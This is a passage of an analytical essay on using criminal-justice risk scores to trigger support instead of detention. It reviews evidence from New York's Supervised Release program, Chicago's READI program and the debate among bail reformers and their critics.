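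Supervised Release sharply reduced both money bail and detention. Participants spent about twice as long in the community with an open case, but they were not significantly more likely to receive a warrant for missing court, and new arrests over nine months did not rise significantly. Participants also had fewer convictions and more dismissals, probably because people who are not in jail have less reason to accept a quick guilty plea. The effects on bail, detention, warrants and felony arrests were similar across racial groups.

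These results support Mayson's proposal, though they don't show that caseworkers lowered anyone's risk. New arrests stayed about the same while far fewer people went to jail. The program offered a less harmful way to get people back to court. The city had not designed it to prevent crime, because state law largely barred judges from considering public safety when they set bail.

The program also took in some people who would otherwise have been released without conditions. Skemer and colleagues found that such releases fell by about as much as bail did. The program had a limited effect citywide because defense lawyers controlled access and judges had the option in fewer than 10% of cases with eligible charges. When the city widened the program in June 2019, detention fell for people charged with nonviolent felonies but not for people charged with misdemeanors. The Center for Justice Innovation's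 *Expanding Supervised Release in NYC* (2022) concludes that the added misdemeanor defendants would probably have gone free without supervision before the change.

In January 2020 New York State ended bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, and New York City opened Supervised Release to every defendant, whatever the charge or risk rating. The Center for Justice Innovation (2021) reported that between then and March 2021, outside Queens, 87% of participants never missed court and 87% were not rearrested for a felony. These results were only slightly worse than in 2018, even though the program had started taking higher-risk people. But the period included the first year of the pandemic, and these figures have no comparison group either.

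### Two lists in Chicago

Both the police and a social program in Chicago have tried predicting individuals' risk. The police used the Strategic Subject List, an algorithm that ranked people by their risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. It fitted a strategy called focused deterrence, in which police offer help to a small number of people and threaten them with heavier punishment if they offend.

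Mayson treats focused deterrence as a warning, because in practice "the carrot tends to get lost." She cites the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who noted early evidence that people in Chicago had not received the promised support. In *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood evaluated the list's 2013 pilot. They found that people on the list were no less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. In January 2020 the city's inspector general reported that the police had ended the program two months earlier, criticized its unreliable scores, and warned that it might have penalized people for arrests that never led to a conviction.

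The Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI Chicago) began in 2017 and also used an algorithm trained on arrest and victimization records. Here a high score led to an offer of an 18-month subsidized job and group cognitive behavioral therapy. Outreach workers could also refer men, and men leaving jail or prison could enter through a separate screening. In *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 2,456 men to receive an offer or to join a control group that could look for help elsewhere.

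Together, the three routes reached a group at very high risk. Before referral, 35% of the men had survived a shooting, and they averaged more than 17 arrests. Over the next 20 months, the control group suffered 11 shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 men. Of those offered a place, 55% attended at least one day, an impressive share for people with so little reason to trust institutions.

READI produced no statistically significant change in its main outcome, an index the researchers had committed to in advance. The index gave equal weight to shooting and homicide victimizations, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence.

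The results differed across the three measures. Participants had 65% fewer arrests for shootings and homicides than comparable men in the control group, or 2.2 fewer per 100 participants. That difference was borderline significant on its own (p = 0.05), but testing three measures makes it more likely that one will appear significant by chance. Adjusting for this raised the p-value to 0.13. Participants also had 12% fewer victimizations and 11% more arrests for other serious violence than the control group, both with wide margins of error.

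Bhatt and colleagues also weighted each crime by its cost to society. By that measure, READI saved between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, or 4 to 18 times what it cost, and the reduction in the social cost of crime was statistically significant. This makes a reasonable case for funding more trials, but the estimate depends heavily on the same fall in shootings and homicides, so it is not independent confirmation.

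The researchers had also planned to compare referral routes, and the results differed between them. Among men referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% (adjusted p = 0.03) and victimizations fell by 43% (adjusted p = 0.08). The fall in victimizations is especially interesting because it does not depend on whether police identify and arrest a shooter.

One possible explanation is that outreach workers knew things that police records did not contain. The algorithm's referrals had higher predicted risk on average, but at almost every level of predicted risk, the men chosen by outreach workers were later involved in more gun violence than its referrals were. Staff also said they passed over men who were not "ready" to change or who faced too many obstacles. But violence fell only among the outreach referrals whom the algorithm also placed at highest risk. The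 researchers conclude that the two methods worked better together, though this part of the analysis was exploratory.

In *Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?*, Grewal, Kang and colleagues (2025) draw on interviews with more than a hundred current and former participants. They note that jobs programs alone have not reduced violence, so the therapy may be essential. Interviews can suggest this explanation but not test it. The trial also stopped measuring outcomes two months after an 18-month job would have ended, and the UChicago Crime Lab's *Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI) Chicago* page lists no later study of outcomes.

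### Why success may not last or spread

Megan Stevenson, Mayson's co-author on pretrial detention, gives a reason to expect modest results. In *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* (2023), she argues that most criminal justice interventions show little lasting effect in rigorous studies. Social forces tend to push people back toward the path they were already on, and a program that succeeds in one place often fails in another. Reentry courts fit this description fairly well, since there were gains in Harlem but none in the five federal districts.

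Stevenson's argument is consistent with Mayson's account of risk. If segregation and a lack of opportunity produce much of the danger, a year with a helpful judge leaves most of the causes in place. Her skepticism therefore counts more against help for individuals than against investment in whole neighborhoods, which Mayson also favors and which is much harder to test in a randomized trial.

It also counts against coercive responses that are supposed to change people, such as ankle monitors. Jail is different because it can prevent crimes in the community without having a lasting effect on the people held there. Supporters of help for the most dangerous defendants would have to show that help prevents enough violence during the months those defendants would otherwise spend in jail. READI has come closest to showing this so far.

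Bhatt and colleagues think policymakers should also consider how serious the harm is and whether any alternative has better evidence, rather than wait for a statistically certain answer. By that standard READI deserves another trial, because shootings do so much harm and the other options are poorly tested. But the same argument applies to many unproven programs, so it supports repeating the experiment more than adopting READI everywhere.

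### High risk and large benefit

Even a program that works on average may help some people far more than others. A risk assessment estimates a person's chance of committing a violent crime without help, but the benefit of helping him is how much that chance would fall. Suppose help would lower one man's risk from 60% to 58% and another's from 30% to 15%. A program with a single place would prevent more crime by giving it to the second man, although a ranking by risk would put the first man ahead.

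Liu, Raji and colleagues argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that designers have focused too much on predicting outcomes and too little on whether the resulting decisions improve them. They suggest that help may be better targeted by each person's expected response to it than by risk. They cite Wisconsin's system for predicting which students will drop out of school, which seems to have had little or no effect on students' success.

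Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk, however. Records can show how often people with certain characteristics were arrested, but nobody observes the same person both with and without help. Researchers need trials large enough to show who responds, and even the READI trial, with 2,456 men, produced only tentative results. Officials may also disregard advice about who would benefit. In an earlier experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers were told which employment program was likely to help each jobseeker most but largely ignored the recommendations, much as Pennsylvania's judges ignored their risk tool.

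READI's results also suggest that people at high risk can benefit most from support, since the men who gained most were at high risk by both the algorithm's estimate and the outreach workers' judgment. STAR's admission rules consider risk and benefit more crudely, as staff choose risky people but turn away those whose addiction or illness the program cannot treat. Officials could also consider both by asking a high-risk person Mayson's question, "What do you need?", and using the answer to decide what to offer.

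Choosing people by expected benefit may leave out the most disadvantaged, a problem Mayson would have to take seriously. Some of the men READI's staff passed over faced too many barriers to take part. If disadvantage makes help less likely to work, a program that prevents the most crime per dollar may give such men no help, even if they are rated high risk.

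## How reformers and critics took up the proposal

Mayson published her article while American bail reformers were becoming divided over risk tools. Many wanted judges to consult a risk score instead of demanding cash bail, which keeps people in jail because they are poor. Civil rights groups feared that judges would keep many of the same people in jail because of their scores.

### A leading advocate turns against scores

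The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had promoted risk tools for years, came out against them in February 2020. In its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*, it wrote that its earlier support had been wrong. Some places that adopted the tools had released many more people, but many had not, and racial disparities had persisted in both groups.

The Institute had always opposed using scores to decide who stays in jail. It now also opposed using them to impose curfews, drug tests or electronic monitoring on people who are released. It still wanted defendants to get help in their communities, but according to their needs "(as opposed to risk)." Mayson proposes much the same help, but would use a risk score to trigger it.

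That November the Institute set out its evidence in *The Case Against Pretrial Risk Assessments*, which the Utah Judicial Council's *Meeting Agenda* (2021) reprints. It cited Mayson for the point that an accurate forecast of a biased outcome reflects the system more than the person. Many of its figures concern the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool developed by the foundation Arnold Ventures. The PSA's AUC for missed court dates was 0.644, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance. More than nine in ten of the people it flagged for violence were not arrested for a violent offense while awaiting trial. The Institute also objected that tools count missing court because of a missed bus the same as fleeing. Only about 3% of released felony defendants skip court and are still missing a year later.

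Mayson could accept most of this, since she also doubts that courts can predict rare violence well. She and the Institute disagree about whether a court can keep using risk scores but change how it responds to them. Mayson treats the forecast and the response as separate decisions, but in the Institute's experience the two were tied together. In its 2019 survey, 73% of counties with a pretrial tool used it to decide between release and detention. Most places also used a grid to convert the score into a level of supervision, although no research showed which conditions suited people with which scores. A higher score could then mean more check-ins, more fees and more chances of going back to jail for breaking a rule.

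The Institute conceded that judges who weigh the same facts without risk assessment tools will reproduce the same disparities less transparently, which is Mayson's main argument against abandoning the tools. Its remedy was to let judges detain people in very few kinds of cases, and only after a full hearing. That would limit the harm from judges' forecasts, but someone at the hearing would still have to estimate how dangerous the defendant was.

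### The researchers' reply

James Austin, Sarah Desmarais and John Monahan drafted an open letter in response, which Mayson and 17 other researchers endorsed. The researchers shared the Institute's goals, including its call to connect defendants with services, and thought risk tools could help achieve them. Judges have to assess risk anyway, often in a few minutes, so the researchers compared the tools with judges' hurried assessments rather than with perfect foresight.

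The drafters later turned the letter into an article. In *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) cite several studies in which judges detained fewer people when they used a tool. Where release rates did not rise, they put much of the blame on judges who ignored the scores. They also argue that showing that tools worsen racial disparities requires comparing decisions made with a tool to decisions made without one. They are right about this, and the Institute had offered no such comparison.

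The letter also unfairly claimed that the Institute had based its charge of racial bias on a single study, ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. The Institute's November report does not cite ProPublica. It relies on a study of 175,000 people arrested in New York City, in which a hypothetical tool wrongly rated 23% of Black defendants and 10% of white defendants as high-risk. Desmarais and colleagues left the claim about ProPublica out of the journal version.

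The two sides also seemed to contradict each other about violence. The Institute held that tools cannot reliably predict it, while the researchers replied that tools predict it much better than chance. Both claims can be true. Suppose 2 in 100 released defendants will be arrested for a violent crime, and a tool flags a group in which 8 in 100 will be. People in that group are four times as likely as the average released defendant to be arrested for a violent crime, yet 92% of them will not be. Such a flag might justify offering someone a caseworker, but it is a very poor reason to jail him.

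This is a good argument for Mayson's proposal, but the researchers did not make it in their letter. They defended the tools, called for a presumption of release, and said that the tools could support pretrial services and diversion. They did not ask courts to make help the default response to a high score, or to stop using scores to choose restrictions. Mayson endorsed the letter although it omitted the change she considers most important.

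### What judges do with a high score

Utah shows how hard that change can be. In October 2021, a committee of the Utah Judicial Council had the Institute's report and the researchers' letter on its agenda for an annual review of the PSA. It also had new guidance from the tool's promoters, who now advised courts to leave detention and cash bail out of any grid based on scores. They also advised courts to avoid red and orange on the grid, to describe even the highest-scoring group as 47% likely to stay free of arrest, and to consider what support each person might need.

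Utah already had a grid that tied bail amounts to PSA scores. If a judge decided that cash bail was necessary, the grid suggested an amount based on the defendant's income and risk of missing court. It recommended $0 for the three lowest scores. For the highest score, it recommended $500 for someone below the poverty line and $5,000 for someone with an income at least twice the poverty line. Some members of a legislative working group worried that the grid contained too many $0 recommendations.

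Lauryn Gouldin, a law professor at Syracuse University, thinks reformers have paid too much attention to measuring risk and too little to what judges do about it. In *Reforming Pretrial Decision-Making* (2020), she argues that a judge's job is to manage risk and help people succeed on release, and she cites Mayson's call for a supportive response. Current tools do little to help with this because they estimate risk before the court intervenes. The PSA also relies on fixed facts, such as past convictions, because staff can easily find them in court records. A judge may therefore learn that a defendant is in the highest risk category without learning whether he needs housing or transportation.

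Mayson's proposal faces a practical problem, because a court cannot tell from a risk score alone what support to offer. Gouldin would add an assessment of needs and adjust the risk estimate for the help available. She would also distinguish between defendants who flee, those who stay in town but avoid the court, and those who miss a hearing because of something like a childcare problem. Courts can do a lot for the last group without scoring anyone's risk, by sending reminders, offering flexible hearing times and allowing a grace period after a missed date.

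In a summary of their work, David Robinson and Logan Koepke (2021), who study civil rights and technology, report a similar objection from advocates who oppose the tools, that today's risk estimates largely ignore the benefits of supportive services. Their full brief, *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019), describes the advocates' alternatives as a form of risk management that counts more risks, including injuries in jail and lasting harm to a defendant's children.

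The Bail Project, a national nonprofit that pays bail for people who cannot afford it, opposes any use of algorithms in pretrial decisions. In *On Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools (Algorithms)*, it argues that a quick score tempts busy judges to skip a proper hearing. It wants courts to hear evidence about each defendant and defendants to have help with transportation, treatment and housing. It does not discuss using a score only to offer help.

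Such a score may not always be necessary, and New York City's Supervised Release program has not depended on one since 2020. If a program has room for everyone who wants it, staff can ask people what they need. A score is most useful when places are scarce, as they were in Los Angeles, and officials then have to defend whom they leave out.

### Who pays, and who may refuse

Kallie Klein, then a second-year student at Yale Law School, made the most direct criticism of Mayson's proposal in *Algorithms, Race, and Reentry*, a 2019 review for the Collateral Consequences Resource Center. Klein largely accepts Mayson's account of prediction but doubts her solution.

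Part of the objection is about money. STAR, the Philadelphia reentry court, drew on law students and a university's psychologists, and many rural counties have neither. Local programs would also differ, so two similar defendants in the same state might get very different treatment. Klein expects many judges to prefer jail and GPS monitoring because the infrastructure already exists. Klein writes that "we need a Plan B" for places that cannot or will not pay for support.

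This is a strong objection to copying STAR everywhere, but some support is cheap. The Pretrial Justice Institute notes that court reminders are the one pretrial practice that research has consistently found to improve attendance, and a rural county can send text messages. Under Mayson's own test for restraint, a county's refusal to fund services does not justify jailing someone if jail would do more harm than good compared with simple release. The fallback for most defendants would then be release with a reminder. A reminder would not address the danger from the few who seem likely to shoot someone, and helping them is expensive. READI Chicago's jobs and therapy cost roughly $50,000 per participant.

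Klein also objects that states following Mayson's logic might make education, drug treatment or mental health care compulsory. Black people would bear more of this interference because they are more likely to be wrongly rated high-risk. Klein concludes that even programs like STAR "would still be state policing of black lives."

Mayson would reply that help restricts a person less than detention does. Whether that is true of compulsory help depends on what would have happened otherwise. For example, a judge might have jailed 20 of 100 high-risk defendants and released the other 80 without conditions. If the judge instead orders treatment for all 100, the 20 are better off, but the 80 have new duties and can be punished for neglecting them. If a quarter of the 80 are jailed for missing sessions, as many people go to jail as before.

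If a judge calls a program voluntary but can still hold a refusal against the defendant at the next hearing, a sensible defendant will treat the offer as an order. Describing the program as meeting a defendant's needs does not prevent this because, as Gouldin points out, officials can decide that a defendant needs surveillance.

Mayson's reply therefore answers Klein's objection only when people can refuse help without penalty, or when compulsory treatment replaces jail. A legislature could write the second condition into law by allowing courts to order treatment only after finding grounds for detention. Judges might stretch those findings to get someone into a program, but they would at least have to justify them in a hearing.

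### Critics who start from race

While Klein worries about what the state would do with a forecast, the legal scholar Sean Hill objects to the forecast itself. Hill argues in *Reading Bail Reform Through a Critical Race Lens* that American law has long treated Black people as dangerous, jailed them on that basis, and then used the number of Black people in jail as proof that they are dangerous. In *Bail Reform and the (False) Racial Promise of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (2021), Hill adds that risk tools make such predictions look legitimate without making them reliable.

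Hill compares bail campaigns in two states. New York's reformers insisted that their bill exclude both risk tools and predictions of danger, and they won such a law in 2019. California's reformers at first supported a bill that included risk tools, partly because the scores would affect only the conditions of release. They had withdrawn their support by the time the governor signed the bill in 2018, because detention would now depend on the scores too.

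The Californian case is a warning for Mayson's proposal, since a promise to limit how a score could be used was abandoned during the passage of a single bill. It is weaker evidence that the tools caused the different results in California and New York, because New York had never allowed judges to consider danger when setting bail, while California's constitution had allowed it for decades, as Hill acknowledges. Hill does not discuss Mayson in the essay, which is about detention and release, not offers of help.

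Jessica Eaglin, then a law professor at Indiana University, argues in *Racializing Algorithms* (2023) that the debate over whether a tool may consider race assumes that race is fixed. People who would exclude race treat it as something a person cannot change. People who would include it treat it as an obvious fact that someone else can record, so whoever builds the tool or collects the data decides each person's race. Eaglin puts Mayson in the second group, quoting her view that "colorblindness is not a meaningful measure of equality." Eaglin also fears that scholars who treat racial inequality as a fixed fact make it seem natural and impossible to change.

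The point about classification is fair. For a tool to weigh three arrests differently for a Black man and a white man in New Orleans, someone has to record each man's race. The charge of making inequality seem natural fits Mayson less well, because she blames segregation and a lack of opportunity and wants officials to address both.

Eaglin's criticism of Mayson concerns race in the design of tools, not the supportive response. But Eaglin also argues that when Black people repeatedly get bad scores, the scores reinforce a belief that they are dangerous. That argument applies to the supportive response too, because an offer of counseling does not remove the label. Eaglin has also warned that prediction helps the state manage poor people through criminal law "rather than offer support and resources outside it." Mayson's idea of using risk data to direct money to whole neighborhoods largely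 avoids both problems, since no individual needs a rating or a court date to benefit.

Chelsea Barabas and several colleagues proposed a more radical change in a 2018 paper, *Interventions over Predictions*. They wanted machine learning to be used to look for possible causes of crime, which researchers could then test, rather than to forecast what individuals will do. Barabas later helped organize a statement against pretrial tools. Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle report in *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* that 27 researchers signed it.

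Mayson's plan to run algorithms "in reverse" as a diagnostic has a similar purpose to Barabas's approach, but Mayson would also keep individual forecasts. Barabas's approach directly addresses the lack of evidence about what works, but it is slow, and judges have to decide current cases with the knowledge they have. Defenders of risk tools want some of the same research. Desmarais and colleagues call for rigorous trials of simple measures such as bus passes and childcare at courthouses.

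### Using scores to empty jails

*Abolition by Algorithm*, a more recent article in the Michigan Law Review, defends algorithms on grounds that might appeal to abolitionists. It proposes that states release people in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest, and stop at the point where crime would begin to rise. It estimates that one algorithm published in 2018 could cut pretrial incarceration by 18.5% to 41.9%. A newer one might allow the release of at least half of the prisoners eligible for parole.

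The article also considers racial disparity in terms of the number of people affected. Its hypothetical country is 12% Black and has a million people behind bars, 33% of them Black. If a fair share is 12%, then 210,000 Black people are locked up because of their race. If an algorithm cut the total to 100,000 without increasing crime, but 40% of those left were Black, the disparity would look worse. Yet the number of Black people locked up because of their race would fall by 87%, to 28,000.

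That is a good reason not to judge a tool only by the ratios in its results, and it supports Mayson's view that equalizing a statistic can miss what matters. But the proposal helps people with low scores most, whereas Mayson is mainly concerned with those with high scores. The 40,000 Black people still behind bars in the example would be the ones the algorithm rated most dangerous, and their release would depend on something lowering their risk.

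A state could combine the two ideas by releasing low-risk people and spending some of the savings on help for the rest. Judges would still have to follow the risk scores, and Pennsylvania's judges mostly ignored theirs. The estimates are of how many people a state could release without crime rising above today's level. If jail causes some of that crime, as Mayson believes, the state could probably release more.

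### Mayson's later position

In later work with Megan Stevenson, Mayson kept her central claim that high risk rarely justifies jail and gave it a firmer basis. For their 2022 article on pretrial detention, they asked people to weigh time in jail against being the victim of a crime, and used the answers to work out how dangerous a defendant would have to be to justify detention.

Their conclusion that no existing tool can identify such defendants is compatible with the open letter, whose signers maintained that tools predict violence much better than chance. A tool can do that and still fall far short of what would justify jail. Mayson has ended up close to the Pretrial Justice Institute on detention, since both would keep scores from deciding who is locked up, but they still disagree about whether courts should have the scores at all.

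The later work strengthens Mayson's case against jail more than her case for support. If almost nobody is dangerous enough to detain, courts should release almost everyone, which they could do without providing any services. A court that wants to spend money on caseworkers or housing still needs evidence that these do more than release alone.
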